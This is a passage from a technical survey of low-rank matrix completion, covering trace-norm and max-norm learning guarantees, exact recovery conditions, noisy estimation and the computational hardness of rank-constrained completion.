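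Because a rank limit ignores scale, it also allows enormous predictions in unobserved entries, as in the 4 by 4 completion problem. The rank bound for general losses therefore needs a cap on the loss. A max-norm limit caps the predictions by itself.

### When the positions are uneven

The trace-norm bound needs uniformly sampled positions, and a better proof could not remove this restriction. Srebro and Shraibman show this with the table of +1s that has a complicated corner. If the table is 1,000 by 1,000 and the corner is 100 by 100, the scaled trace norm is at most 2.42 whatever signs fill the corner, by the same sum as for the Hadamard matrix. A limit of 3 therefore allows all 2^10,000 ways of filling the corner.

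Suppose every observation falls in the corner. After 10,000 random draws with repetition, about 6,300 of its cells have appeared at least once and about 3,700 have not. The learner can match every observed sign and stay within the limit whatever signs it gives the other 3,700 cells. If the signs are coin tosses, any prediction for those cells is wrong half the time, although some matrix within the limit gets all of them right.

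A max-norm limit prevents this. A typical 100 by 100 table of random signs has a spectral norm of about 20. Srebro and Shraibman's lower bound on max-complexity is √(nm) divided by the spectral norm, so the max-complexity of such a table is at least 5. A max-norm limit of 3 therefore rules out most ways of filling the corner, whatever values the rest of the table has.

The example shows only a modest difference at this size, because 10,000 observations are few for a 1,000 by 1,000 table even when they are spread evenly. The difference grows with the table. The corner can have side n^(2/3), and so n^(4/3) cells, whereas about n log n evenly spread observations are enough. For a million users and a million films, the corner has 100 million cells and n ln n is about 14 million.

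Real ratings are very uneven, since a few users rate thousands of films and most rate a handful. Salakhutdinov and Srebro therefore proposed in 2010 to weight the trace norm by how often each row and column appears in the data. Let p_i be the probability that an observation falls in row i, and q_a the probability that it falls in column a. The weighted trace norm is the trace norm of X after multiplying each row i by √p_i and each column a by √q_a. In terms of the factors it equals

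min ½( Σ p_i |U_i|² + Σ q_a |V_a|² )

over all pairs with UVᵀ = X. It is an average of squared row lengths, as the scaled trace norm is, but a user with many ratings counts for more in it. With uniform positions the two norms are the same. In the corner example, each of the first 100 rows and columns now has weight 1/100 and all the others have weight 0. Most fillings of the corner then have a weighted trace norm of at least 5, and a limit of 3 excludes them.

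Salakhutdinov and Srebro showed that the weights fix one situation in which the ordinary trace norm fails, but they did not prove a general guarantee. Foygel, Shamir and colleagues (2011) proved one in *Learning with the Weighted Trace-norm under Arbitrary Sampling Distributions* and found that the weights alone are not always enough. If the row and column of an observation are independent, or if all rows are equally likely and all columns are equally likely, then the learner's error exceeds that of the best matrix in the class by at most a constant times √(kn log n/|S|). Here √k is the limit on the weighted norm, n is the length of the matrix's longer side and |S| is the number of observed entries. A matrix of rank k with entries between −1 and 1 always satisfies the norm limit, whatever the weights. Independence is a strange assumption for ratings, though, because it would mean that all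 users choose what to watch in the same way.

Without such conditions, and for a bounded loss, the guarantee weakens to the cube root of kn log n/|S|. Reducing the error tenfold then takes a thousand times as many observations instead of a hundred. One of their constructions proves that the cube root is the best possible up to logarithms. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 table has 13,500 observations, and nine users supply a sixth of them, spread over 500 films that no one else rates. These 4,500 cells hold arbitrary signs and the rest hold zeros. Each of these films' columns has a weight of only 1/3,000, so the whole table's weighted norm is at most a half. About 61% of the 4,500 cells never appear in the sample. A matrix that copies the observed signs and is zero elsewhere fits the sample perfectly and satisfies the limit, but has an expected loss of about 0.1.

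For an unbounded loss, such as absolute error, there may be no guarantee. Suppose one user rates only one film, nobody else rates that film, and this cell is sampled with probability 1/|S|. A matrix with the value |S| in that cell and zeros elsewhere has a weighted trace norm of exactly 1. With probability at least 1/4, the cell does not appear in the sample, and the learner may then predict |S| there, which is 10,000 stars for a sample of 10,000 ratings. This error adds about 1 to the expected loss, however large the sample.

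Both constructions rely on rows or columns whose weight is too small, and very large weights do no harm. The fix is to smooth the weights by raising the small ones, for example by replacing p_i with ½(p_i + 1/n) and q_a with ½(q_a + 1/m). With 1,000 users, 1,000 films and 10,000 observations, the matrix with a single entry of 10,000 then has a weighted norm of 5.5, well over the limit of 1. Foygel and colleagues prove that smoothing restores the square-root guarantee for every distribution and every loss with a bounded slope. Their result concerns growth rates, and smoothing may change very little in small tables. For the table with nine busy users, it raises the bound on the norm only from 0.50 to 0.51.

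In practice p and q are unknown, so people use the frequencies in the sample. The same guarantee holds with smoothed sample frequencies, which may even be better than the true probabilities. Part of the logarithm in the trace-norm bound comes from rows that are overrepresented by chance, and weighting by the actual counts compensates for that. In simulations that recovered rank-2 matrices, weighting by sample frequencies noticeably reduced the error even though the observed positions were chosen uniformly. On Netflix's ratings, smoothed weights did slightly better than unsmoothed ones.

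In 2012, Foygel and colleagues defined norms that lie between the trace norm and the max-norm and average only the longest rows. These norms give a meaningful guarantee from about kn observations, without the trace norm's logarithmic factor, and for a richer class of matrices than the max-norm guarantee covers.

All of these guarantees bound error under the distribution that produced the observations. This is a limitation for a recommender, which has to predict ratings for films the user has not chosen to watch. If observations never fall in some part of the table, D(X) gives that part no weight, and a bound on D(X) holds whatever X predicts there, with or without smoothing.

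### Guarantees for the plain trace norm under any distribution

The plain trace norm often works well on uneven data, but for some years theory could not explain why. The direct bound is too weak to help. If all draws land on a single cell, the random signs there add up to about √|S|, and a matrix can put its whole trace norm A in that cell, so R is about A/√|S|. With A = n, as for a scaled trace norm of 1, R is small only if there are more draws than cells in the table.

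Shamir and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Matrix Completion with the Trace Norm*, showed that either of two modest changes is enough. One is to assume a bounded loss, which is natural for ratings between 1 and 5. Their proof separates the cells that the sample hits often from the others:

1. Choose a number p, and call a cell heavy if more than p observations land on it.
2. In a heavy cell with h hits, the random signs add up to about √h, and the loss there is at most some constant b. All heavy cells together contribute at most b/√p to R.
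3. On the remaining cells the spectral norm of the sign matrix is at most a constant times √p(√n + √m), so their contribution is at most of the order of A√p(√n + √m)/|S|.
4. Choosing p so that the two contributions are equal gives a total of the order of √(A(√n + √m)/|S|).

For an n by n table and A = n, this becomes small once |S| is well above n^(3/2), under any distribution whatsoever.

The other change is to drop the assumption that observations are independent draws, since no cell appears twice in a real data set. One can instead take a fixed set of known entries, split it at random into a training half and a test half, and ask only for good predictions on the test half, as researchers do when they evaluate a method. No cell is heavy in this setting, and about n^(3/2) entries are again enough, this time with R independent of any bound on the loss. A second version of this result adapts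 to the data by using the largest number of known entries in any row or column. When the entries are spread evenly, about n of them are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

The n^(3/2) observations are also necessary. The corner example gave only n^(4/3), and in 2011 Foygel and colleagues could say only that the true requirement lay between the two. A band of full rows is a worse case than a square corner. In a 1,000 by 1,000 table, put arbitrary signs in 31 full rows and zeros elsewhere. The trace norm is at most √31 × √31,000, or about 980, so even a scaled limit of 1 leaves 31,000 cells free, compared with 10,000 for a corner. If the distribution samples only the band, a learner with fewer than 31,000 observations has no information about some of those cells.

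In a million by million table, a thousand ratings per user is only 0.1% of the entries, but uniformly sampled positions need only about 14 ratings per user, times a constant. The result explains why the plain trace norm does not fail completely on uneven data, but hardly explains why it does well. Bounding the predictions seems to matter little in practice. When Shamir and Shalev-Shwartz clipped predictions to the range from 1 to 5 on 100,000 MovieLens film ratings, the root-mean-square error fell from 0.954 to 0.949, and only 0.7% of the predictions had been outside that range. They conjectured that minimising the loss on bounded data under a trace-norm limit always gives bounded predictions.

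### Constants, squared error and newer bounds

Most of these bounds give little or no information at ordinary table sizes. With n = m = 1,000, M² = 5 and half the table observed, the max-norm bound with its published constant of 17 allows a gap of 2.4. The smaller constant that follows from R, about 4.2, still allows a gap of 0.6, for entries that are mostly below 1. Srebro and Shraibman regarded the relations between the three measures, not the numbers, as the main result of their work, and that seems the right way to read the bounds. They show which property of the fitted matrix the required data should grow with, but they can't establish whether 200,000 ratings are enough for a given table. A held-out test set is a much better way to check that.

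They are also pessimistic for squared error. The general bounds require about 1/ε² observations for a gap of ε, but the slope of squared error vanishes as the error does, so a nearly perfect fit has a loss that fluctuates less from sample to sample. Foygel and Srebro use this to show that, for a table within mean squared error σ² of a rank-r matrix with entries at most 1, a max-norm limit reaches σ² + ε with about

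(r(n + m)/ε) × ((σ² + ε)/ε) × log³(1/ε)

observations. If the table has exactly rank r, then σ² = 0 and the middle factor is 1, which leaves 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The gain is smaller than it looks for moderate ε, because at ε = 0.01 the cubed logarithm is about 98, nearly as large as the factor of 100 that disappeared. They assume nothing about the noise except a generous cap on its size. They also prove that no method can give such a guarantee for squared error without some limit on how spiky the low-rank matrix is.

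*Sharp Bounds for Multiple Models in Matrix Completion* (2024) removes the logarithm of the table's size from the error bounds for three estimators, and the resulting bounds match the known lower limits. It assumes that the matrix has rank at most r and bounded entries. The observed positions may be spread unevenly, as long as no row or column receives much more than its share. *Low-rank Distributional Matrix Completion* (2026) extends the analysis to tables in which every cell holds a probability distribution. The trace norm and the size of the largest entry together control the sampling error there too, but the bound includes a logarithm.

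*Generalization Bounds for Semi-supervised Matrix Completion with Distributional Side Information* (2025) studies the case where many positions are known but few values, as when a company knows what everybody watched but has few ratings. It builds on an earlier result for tables in which d known features describe each row and each column. For such tables, the number of labelled entries needed is about d times the rank, up to logarithmic factors, and does not grow in proportion to the number of users or films.

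## Recovering a low-rank matrix by minimising its trace norm

Bounds on prediction error assume nothing about the table being predicted. Suppose instead that the observations come from a matrix X₀ whose rank r is much smaller than n and m, and that the learner wants to recover X₀ itself. Minimising the trace norm recovers X₀ if X₀ has the smallest trace norm of all matrices that fit the observations.

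### How many measurements a perfect search needs

An n by m matrix of rank r has r(n + m − r) degrees of freedom. Its two factors contain r(n + m) numbers, but r² of these are redundant because inserting an invertible r by r matrix and its inverse between the factors leaves the product unchanged. A 20 by 20 matrix of rank 2 therefore has 80 − 4 = 76 degrees of freedom, though it has 400 entries. *Almost everywhere injectivity conditions for the matrix recovery problem* (2017) proves that no method can recover almost every matrix of rank r from fewer measurements than degrees of freedom.

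In principle one extra measurement is enough. Eldar, Needell and Plan (2011), in *Unicity conditions for low-rank matrix recovery*, consider Gaussian measurements, which are weighted sums of the entries with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution, and an ideal search that always finds the lowest-rank matrix that fits them. With 77 measurements this search recovers any one fixed matrix of the example's size and rank with probability 1. Recovering every such matrix from the same set of weights takes more measurements, because no two such matrices may then produce the same measurements. The difference between two matrices of rank 2 can have rank 4, and matrices of rank 4 have 4 × 36 = 144 degrees of freedom. Eldar and her co-authors prove that 144 measurements are enough.

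Every known exact algorithm for this search takes impractically long on large tables. Minimising the trace norm is the practical substitute, and the figures to judge it by are 77 and 144.

### Why the minimum can have exactly low rank

Suppose the only measurement of a 2 by 2 matrix is 2X₁₁ + X₂₂ = 2. The fit with the smallest Frobenius norm is diag(0.8, 0.4), which has rank 2, while the fit with the smallest trace norm is diag(1, 0), which has rank 1. The fits differ because the Frobenius ball is round and the trace-norm ball has corners. The matrices with trace norm at most 1 are the weighted averages of rank-one matrices with Frobenius norm 1, and those rank-one matrices are the corners. If we inflate the trace-norm ball from zero until it first touches the flat set of matrices that fit the measurement, it tends to touch at a corner or on a small face spanned by a few corners, where the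 matrices have low rank.

*The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues, 2010) gives an exact condition for recovering a matrix X₀ from linear measurements by minimising the trace norm. A descent direction at X₀ is one along which a small step does not raise the trace norm. X₀ is the unique minimiser exactly when moving along any descent direction changes at least one measurement. Matrices of lower rank have a smaller set of descent directions, so they are easier to recover.

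The example also shows how minimising the trace norm can fail. The matrix diag(0, 2) fits the measurement too, and it has rank 1. Adding a small positive t to its first diagonal entry and subtracting 2t from its second leaves the measurement unchanged but lowers the trace norm from 2 to 2 − t. So if diag(0, 2) were the true matrix, minimising the trace norm would not recover it.

We can certify that X₀ has the smallest trace norm of any fit, without trying every direction, by finding a weighted combination Z of the measurement matrices that equals PQᵀ + W. Here P and Q hold the singular vectors of X₀, and W has spectral norm at most 1 and acts only on directions perpendicular to those of X₀. Z then has spectral norm 1, so the sum of its entrywise products with any matrix is at most that matrix's trace norm, with equality for X₀. This sum is the same for every fit, because Z combines the measurement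 matrices and all fits match the same measurements. No fit can therefore have a smaller trace norm than X₀. In the example, half the weight matrix is diag(1, ½), which certifies diag(1, 0) with W = diag(0, ½). Certifying diag(0, 2) would need Z = diag(2, 1), whose W has spectral norm 2, above the limit of 1.

For Gaussian measurements, the size of the set of descent directions determines how many measurements are necessary. Chandrasekaran et al. prove that 3r(2n − r) are enough for an n by n matrix of rank r, which is three times the degrees of freedom. Eldar et al. cite experiments in which about twice the degrees of freedom, 4nr − 2r², were enough. *Living on the edge* (2013) gives a formula for the threshold between success and failure that becomes exact as the matrix grows. The threshold is about 140 for the 20 by 20 example, and it approaches three times the degrees of freedom when the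 rank is a tiny fraction of n.

| Method | What it recovers | Gaussian measurements for n = m = 20, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rank search | one fixed matrix | 77 |
| Ideal rank search | every matrix of rank 2 | 144 |
| Trace norm, large-n threshold | one fixed matrix | about 140 |
| Trace norm, rule from experiments | one fixed matrix | about 152 |
| Trace norm, proved bound | one fixed matrix | 228 |

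So for one fixed matrix, minimising the trace norm needs two or three times as many measurements as an infeasible search, an increase that Eldar and her co-authors consider very reasonable. The guarantees for recovering every matrix at once are much looser. For the trace norm, they quote 16nr measurements, which is 640 here, more than the number of entries in the matrix.

### Restricted isometry

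The first recovery theorem for the trace norm came from Recht and colleagues, who required the measurements to preserve the size of low-rank matrices approximately. Their restricted isometry constant δ_r is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_r)‖X‖_F ≤ ‖𝒜(X)‖ ≤ (1 + δ_r)‖X‖_F

holds for every X of rank at most r, where ‖𝒜(X)‖ is the length of the list of measurements. If δ_2r is below 1, X₀ is the only matrix of rank at most r that fits. A second one would differ from X₀ by a nonzero matrix of rank at most 2r whose measurements were all zero.

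If δ_5r is below 1/10, X₀ is also the matrix of least trace norm. The proof takes the minimiser, subtracts X₀ and shows that the difference R must be zero:

1. Split R into R₀, of rank at most 2r, and a remainder R_c whose rows and columns are perpendicular to those of X₀.
2. Because of this perpendicularity, adding R_c to X₀ raises the trace norm by the whole trace norm of R_c. Adding R₀ can lower it by at most the trace norm of R₀. The minimiser's trace norm is no larger than that of X₀, so R_c has at most the trace norm of R₀.
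3. Cut R_c into pieces of rank 3r, largest singular values first. The Frobenius norms of all pieces after the first add up to at most √(2/3), or about 0.8165, times that of R₀.
4. R₀ and the first piece together have rank at most 5r, so their measurements have length at least 0.9‖R₀‖_F. The measurements of the other pieces have a total length of at most 1.1 × 0.8165‖R₀‖_F, or about 0.898‖R₀‖_F, so they cannot cancel all of it. Something is left over unless R₀ is zero, yet the measurements of R are all zero because both matrices fit.

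The constant 1/10 only just makes the last step of the proof work, and the proof is not designed to find the best value. For the simpler problem of recovering sparse vectors, which corresponds to diagonal matrices, Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, give the best constant as 1/√2. This constant is for a condition on vectors with twice as many nonzero entries as the true vector, defined using squared lengths.

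Recht and colleagues proved that random weights satisfy the condition with overwhelming probability when the number of measurements exceeds a constant times r(n + m) log(nm). The weights may be Gaussian, random signs, or zero with probability two-thirds. Candès and Plan (2010) removed the logarithm in *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery*, so a constant number of measurements per degree of freedom is enough. But checking the condition for a particular set of weights is at least as hard as the original rank problem, so the condition justifies random designs but is of little use for assessing a specific one.

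Matrix completion violates the condition if even one cell is missing. The matrix with a 1 in the missing cell and zeros elsewhere has rank 1 and Frobenius norm 1, but all its measurements are zero, so δ₁ is at least 1. A theorem about completion must exclude such matrices by an assumption about X₀.

### Incoherence

Candès and Recht point out that if X₀ is this single-entry matrix and the learner sees a random 90% of its cells, there is a 10% chance of seeing only zeros, and then no method could tell that the matrix is not zero. They exclude such cases using a quantity called coherence. The coherence of P, which has n rows, is its largest squared row length divided by the average squared row length, r/n. It ranges from 1, when all rows are equally long, to n/r, when the singular vectors concentrate on r rows. The single-entry matrix has the highest possible coherence on both sides. High coherence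 on one side is enough to prevent recovery. A matrix with arbitrary numbers in its first row and zeros elsewhere has rank 1, and its Q can be perfectly spread out, but no method could infer a missing number in that row from the other entries.

Even with the lowest coherence, completion needs more observations than the degrees of freedom by a logarithmic factor. Suppose 1,000 users form 100 groups of ten, 1,000 films form 100 matching groups, and a cell is 1 if the groups match and 0 otherwise. The table has rank 100 and coherence 1. If the learner misses all ten nonzero cells in a user's row, those cells could hold any multiple of the group's pattern without raising the rank. When the learner sees half the table at random, this happens to a given user or film with probability 1/1,024, so about two of the 2,000 are unrecoverable. In a large table of rank r whose longer side is n, this stops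 happening only at about nr log n observations. Candès and Tao proved in *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) that any method needs at least on the order of μnr log n observations, where μ is the coherence.

Proofs for the trace norm have moved towards this limit in steps, all assuming uniformly random positions:

| Work | Entries that are enough, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Candès and Recht, 2008, for low ranks | n^1.2 r log n |
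| *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion*, 2013 | nr log² n |
| *Leave-one-out Approach for Matrix Completion*, 2018 | μr log(μr) n log n |

The first two rows treat the coherence as a constant. *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion* (2013) also dropped an assumption needed in earlier proofs, that no entry of PQᵀ exceeds √(r/(nm)) by more than a constant factor. For a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, P equals Q and the diagonal of PPᵀ averages r/n, which is √r times the permitted size. The assumption had therefore raised the number of observed entries required for these matrices from nr to nr². *Leave-one-out Approach for Matrix Completion* (2018) proves a requirement within a factor log(μr) of the lower limit. Every row concerns the same minimisation problem, so only the guarantees proved for it have improved.

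For a million by million table of rank 10, nr log n is about 138 million, or 0.014% of the cells, ignoring any constant factor. If the fraction of observed cells stays fixed, the requirement becomes easier to meet as tables grow. *Matrix Completion Survey* (2025) compares 30% of the cells with μnr log n. At rank 5 and coherence 1, the observed cells number 1.3 times μnr log n for n = 100 and 8.7 times for n = 1,000.

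### Noise and shrinkage

When the measurements are noisy, the learner minimises the squared misfit plus λ times the trace norm. For random measurements, Candès and Plan prove that the resulting estimate's error is within a constant factor of the error of an "oracle" that already knows X₀'s column space and estimates only the remaining numbers by least squares. The estimate's error is also within a constant factor of the best worst-case error any method can reach.

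Tight error bounds for matrix completion took longer to prove. *Accurate low-rank matrix recovery from a small number of linear measurements* (2009) notes that the first stability theorem overestimates the oracle's error by a factor of about √n. *Nuclear norm penalization and optimal rates for noisy low rank matrix completion* (2010) reduced this factor to a logarithmic one. If the entries and the noise are of order 1, the mean squared error is of order nr log n/|S|, where |S| is the number of observed cells.

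Experiments had suggested that the early bound was too pessimistic. *Matrix Completion With Noise* (2009) reports recovering a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with a root-mean-square error of 0.24 when every observed entry had noise of variance 1. For matrices of rank 2, the error was close to 1.68 × √(degrees of freedom/|S|), which is 1.68 times the oracle's error. By this formula, an error of 0.24 corresponds to about 196,000 observed entries, a fifth of the matrix, from which the oracle's error would be 0.14.

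Most of the factor 1.68 is bias. Suppose for simplicity that the learner sees every cell of a 1,000 by 1,000 table with noise of variance 1, and that X₀ has two large singular values. The singular values of the noise reach about 2√1,000 ≈ 63, so λ has to be about 63 to remove it. The penalty subtracts λ from every singular value, so it also shrinks the two from X₀ by 63 each, which adds 2 × 63² ≈ 8,000 to the total squared error. The unavoidable error is 3,996, one unit per degree of freedom. The total squared error is therefore about three times the unavoidable part, which is a factor of √3 ≈ 1.73 in root-mean-square error. A smaller λ would reduce the bias but leave some noise in the estimate, raising its rank.

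The simplest way to correct the shrinkage is to use the penalty only to choose the singular directions, then refit their singular values without it. For the fully known Y = diag(5, 2, 0.5) and λ = 1, refitting turns (4, 1, 0) into (5, 2, 0). It also removes the 8,000 in the calculation above, as long as the penalty picked two directions close to the real ones. Nonconvex penalties, such as weight decay on a product of three matrices, shrink large singular values less, but a local minimum is then no longer guaranteed to be global.

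### When the penalty finds the right rank

Small error does not imply the right rank, since a tiny spurious singular value adds little error but raises the rank by one. Bach (2007), in *Consistency of trace norm minimization*, asks when the estimate approaches X₀ and also has its rank. The matrix's size is fixed, the number of noisy measurements N grows, and the outcome depends on how quickly λ shrinks:

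| λ as N grows | Error | Rank of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| does not go to zero | does not vanish | – |
| shrinks faster than 1/√N | of order 1/√N | too high, with probability approaching 1 |
| shrinks like 1/√N | of order 1/√N | right with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 |
| goes to zero more slowly than 1/√N | of order λ | depends on the measurements |

Getting the rank right reliably therefore requires a λ so large that bias makes up most of the error, and even then the measurements must satisfy a condition. Suppose each observation pairs a row with features x and a column with features y, and its expected value is xᵀX₀y. Bach defines a matrix Λ that measures how strongly the features along X₀'s singular directions correlate with the features perpendicular to them. If the spectral norm of Λ is below 1, trace-norm minimisation with a suitable λ recovers both the matrix and its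 rank, but if it is above 1, no λ recovers both.

Suppose X₀ is 2 by 2 and uses only the first feature on each side, which has variance 1. Then Λ is a single number: the covariance between the two features on one side times the same covariance on the other. If the second feature on each side has standard deviation 2 and correlation 0.8 with the first, each covariance is 1.6 and Λ is 2.56, so the penalty fails. Rescaling the second feature to standard deviation 1 reduces Λ to 0.64, and the penalty succeeds. The condition therefore depends partly on the features' units, which is a good reason to standardise them first. If all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, Λ is zero.

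Bach's simulations with 4 by 4 matrices of rank 2 agree with this. When Λ had norm 0.49, the range of λ that gave both the right rank and a small error widened as the data grew. When Λ had norm 4.78, the values of λ that gave the right rank still gave a large error with 100,000 measurements.

Bach's remedy is an adaptive penalty. He first estimates the matrix by ordinary least squares, then penalises each direction less the larger its singular value in that estimate. In one version the weight is the inverse of the singular value, so directions with estimated singular values of 5 and 0.1 get weights of 0.2 and 10. This recovers both the matrix and its rank without any condition on Λ, and for large N the error is what it would be if the singular directions were known in advance. However, the least-squares estimate requires at least as many measurements as the matrix has entries. Bach says explicitly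 that his analysis does not cover matrix completion.

### Approximate reconstruction without incoherence

Incoherence is necessary for exact recovery because every cell must be correct, but it can be dropped if the aim is a small average error. For example, if a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, predicting zero everywhere gets the 1 wrong, but the mean squared error is one millionth.

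Foygel and Srebro proved a max-norm guarantee for squared error that covers a matrix X₀ of rank r with entries of size at most 1. It needs r(n + m) observations, up to factors that depend on the accuracy, with no dependence on coherence and no log n factor. By comparison, the exact-recovery theorem they cite requires rn log² n observations even for perfectly incoherent matrices. Noise that is neither independent nor zero on average can make X₀ impossible to identify, for example if X₀ plus the noise has lower rank than X₀, so for such noise they bound only the error in predicting the noisy table. With independent noise of mean zero, the same number of observations brings the estimate close to X₀ itself.

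A limit on the average squared entry cannot replace the limit on the largest entry. Suppose the first ten columns of a 1,000 by 1,000 table contain random entries of +10 and −10 and the rest are zero. The rank is at most 10 and the average squared entry is 1. Observing half the cells gives no information about the signs of the roughly 5,000 unobserved entries in those columns. The best prediction any method can make for each is 0, which gives a squared error of 100 per cell, or 0.5 averaged over the whole table. Predicting zero everywhere would give an average squared error of 1.

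The same 5,000 mistakes each add only 10 to the total absolute error, an average of 0.05 per entry. This is why Foygel and Srebro's trace-norm guarantee for absolute error can allow spiky matrices, while no guarantee for squared error can. Incoherence also limits spikes, since they prove that the largest entry of a matrix with rank r and coherence μ is at most μr times its root-mean-square entry. The spiky table has coherence 100 because its rows use only ten of the thousand columns.

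## Computing a solution under a rank limit or a norm limit

Guarantees about prediction and recovery apply to the solution of a minimisation problem. The rank limit and the norm limit differ far more in how hard that solution is to compute than in how many observations they need.

### Missing entries make a rank limit hard

The average of two rank-1 matrices can have rank 2, as with diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), so the matrices within a rank limit do not form a convex set. An algorithm that minimises a loss under such a limit can therefore stop at a local minimum that is not the global minimum.

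That danger doesn't always arise. When every entry is known and counts equally, the truncated singular value decomposition gives the best fit. It also works with unequal weights if each is the product of a row weight and a column weight, because one can multiply every entry by the square root of its weight, truncate, and undo the scaling. It is also easy to check whether a table with gaps has a rank-1 completion that matches every known entry exactly, since all rows of the completed table must be multiples of a single row.

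When no table within the rank limit fits the known entries exactly, there may be no closest fit either. One example is the table with rows (1, ?) and (0, 1). The rank-1 table with rows (1, 1/ε) and (ε, 1) matches every known entry except the 0, which it misses by ε, so the fit keeps improving as ε shrinks and the missing entry grows without bound. Minimising the trace norm instead fills the gap with 0.

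A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Gillis and Glineur (2010), in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard*, proved two theorems about fitting a rank-1 matrix to an n by m table:

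- If the entries are 0 or 1 and each cell has a weight above 0 and at most 1, it is NP-hard to come within 2⁻¹¹(nm)⁻⁶ of the lowest weighted squared error.
- If the entries lie between 0 and 1 and some are missing, it is NP-hard to come within 2⁻¹²(nm)⁻⁷ of the lowest squared error on the known entries.

The proof of the first theorem uses a table of likes (1) and dislikes (0). If every user in one group likes every film in another group, the matrix with 1s in that block and 0s elsewhere has rank 1, and its squared error is the number of likes outside the block. When the dislikes carry a large enough weight, the best rank-1 fit comes as close as we like to the largest such block, and finding that block is known to be NP-hard.

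For the second theorem, Gillis and Glineur produce the same effect using only missing entries. For each dislike of a film a by a user i, they add a new row and a new column and put a large number d where the two cross. They put a 0 where user i meets the new column and another where the new row meets film a, and leave the other new cells empty. Reproducing d requires a large factor for the new row or the new column. Because of the two 0s, a large factor for the new row forces film a's factor to be nearly zero, and a large factor for the new column does the same to user i's. Either way, the prediction for user i and film a is nearly zero.

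Placing k copies of the table along the diagonal of a larger one extends the result to any fixed rank k. However, the result concerns only extremely high accuracy. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table with gaps, the second bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Gillis and Glineur call their approximation results "rather weak" and leave open whether one can come within a constant factor of the lowest error.

### Allowing a higher rank and small errors

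Most people who fill in tables would accept rank 20 where rank 10 is possible, and predictions that miss the known ratings by a little. Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, proved that the problem stays NP-hard with both kinds of slack. Suppose that all entries, known and predicted, must lie between −θ and θ. For every sufficiently large d and every ε from 2^(−ad) to 1/7, it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of partly filled table:

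- tables with a completion of rank at most d that matches every known entry exactly and has the lowest possible coherence
- tables for which every matrix within ε of each known entry has rank at least bd/(ε² log(1/ε))

Here a and b are positive constants, and θ can be any number from 1 up to a doubly exponential function of d. So for any fixed factor, say 100, there is an error ε at which finding even a completion of rank 100d is NP-hard when d is large. For errors that are zero or exponentially small in d, the second rank rises to about 2^(d/2). Chawin and Haviv prove the same gaps for completions that must be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues.

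Filling in a matrix under a rank limit is linked to graph colouring, a known hard problem in which we colour the points of a network so that no two joined points share a colour. We give each point a row and a column, put 1 on the diagonal and 0 in every cell that pairs two joined points, and leave the rest empty. If k colours are enough, we can give each point a row in both factors with a 1 in the position of its colour and 0s elsewhere. The product of the factors matches all the known cells and has rank at most k.

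Conversely, a low-rank completion gives a colouring. If its rank is at most k and its entries are at most θ in size, the bound on the max-norm lets us choose factors U and V with short rows. We divide the space of possible rows of U into small cells and colour each point i by the cell containing U_i. If two joined points i and j were in the same cell, U_i and U_j would be nearly equal, so U_i · V_j would be close to U_j · V_j, which is at least 1 − ε. But U_i · V_j approximates a known 0, so it is at most ε. This is a contradiction when ε is below ½ and the cells are small enough, so the colouring is valid. The number of colours depends only on k, θ and ε.

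Each diagonal entry in these tables is 1, so every exact completion of an n by n table has a trace norm of at least n. The identity matrix and the rank-3 completion of a three-colourable network both have trace norm n. Minimising the trace norm is easy here, but it does not favour rank 3 over rank n. Both hardness theorems concern the worst possible choice of known cells. They are consistent with the recovery theorems for the trace norm, which assume that the known cells are at random positions.

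### What the hardness results rest on

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no fast algorithm. The conjecture was still open on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) ranked it as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Gillis and Glineur's theorems and those of Chawin and Haviv need no assumption beyond P ≠ NP.

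An earlier result, by Hardt, Meka, Raghavendra and Weitz in 2014, needed stronger assumptions. Under them, for any ranks d₂ > d₁ ≥ 3, any ε below ½ and any bound on the size of the entries, no fast algorithm can distinguish partially filled matrices that have a completion of rank d₁ from those whose every approximate completion has rank at least d₂. This holds even when a constant fraction of the entries is known. According to Chawin and Haviv, the proof assumed that graph colouring and a related problem about independent sets (sets of vertices with no edges between them) are hard, and these assumptions rested on variants of the Unique Games Conjecture.

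A unique game is a list of constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of either fixes the value of the other. The conjecture was that no efficient algorithm can distinguish games in which almost all constraints can hold at once from games in which almost none can. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, together with a computer-checked version. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) states the theorem as a reduction from the NP-complete problem 3SAT to games in which either at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can hold at once or at most a fraction δ can.

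That does not settle colouring, because a valid colouring has to respect every edge, not just 99% of them. The colouring results need games in which all the constraints can hold, and the constraints in such games are looser. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, September 2026) proves a hardness theorem for games of this kind, where up to four values of one variable go with the same value of the other. Such a theorem was already known to imply that colouring three-colourable networks with any fixed number of colours is NP-hard. By the argument with cells, the 2014 statement then follows from P ≠ NP alone. For any fixed ranks and cap, it is now stronger than the 2025 theorems, which require a large d and an error of at most 1/7.

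Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3SAT requires exponential time, was refuted the same October. None of these completion results used the hypothesis, but it can no longer be used to argue that low-rank completion takes exponential time in the worst case. If P ≠ NP, low-rank completion still takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

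### Convex programs for the norm

The trace-norm problem has a standard form, the semidefinite program, in which one minimises a linear function of a matrix that satisfies linear conditions and has no negative eigenvalues. For a table of likes and dislikes, Srebro and colleagues write it as follows:

minimise ½(trace of A + trace of B) + c × (total hinge loss of X on the observed cells)

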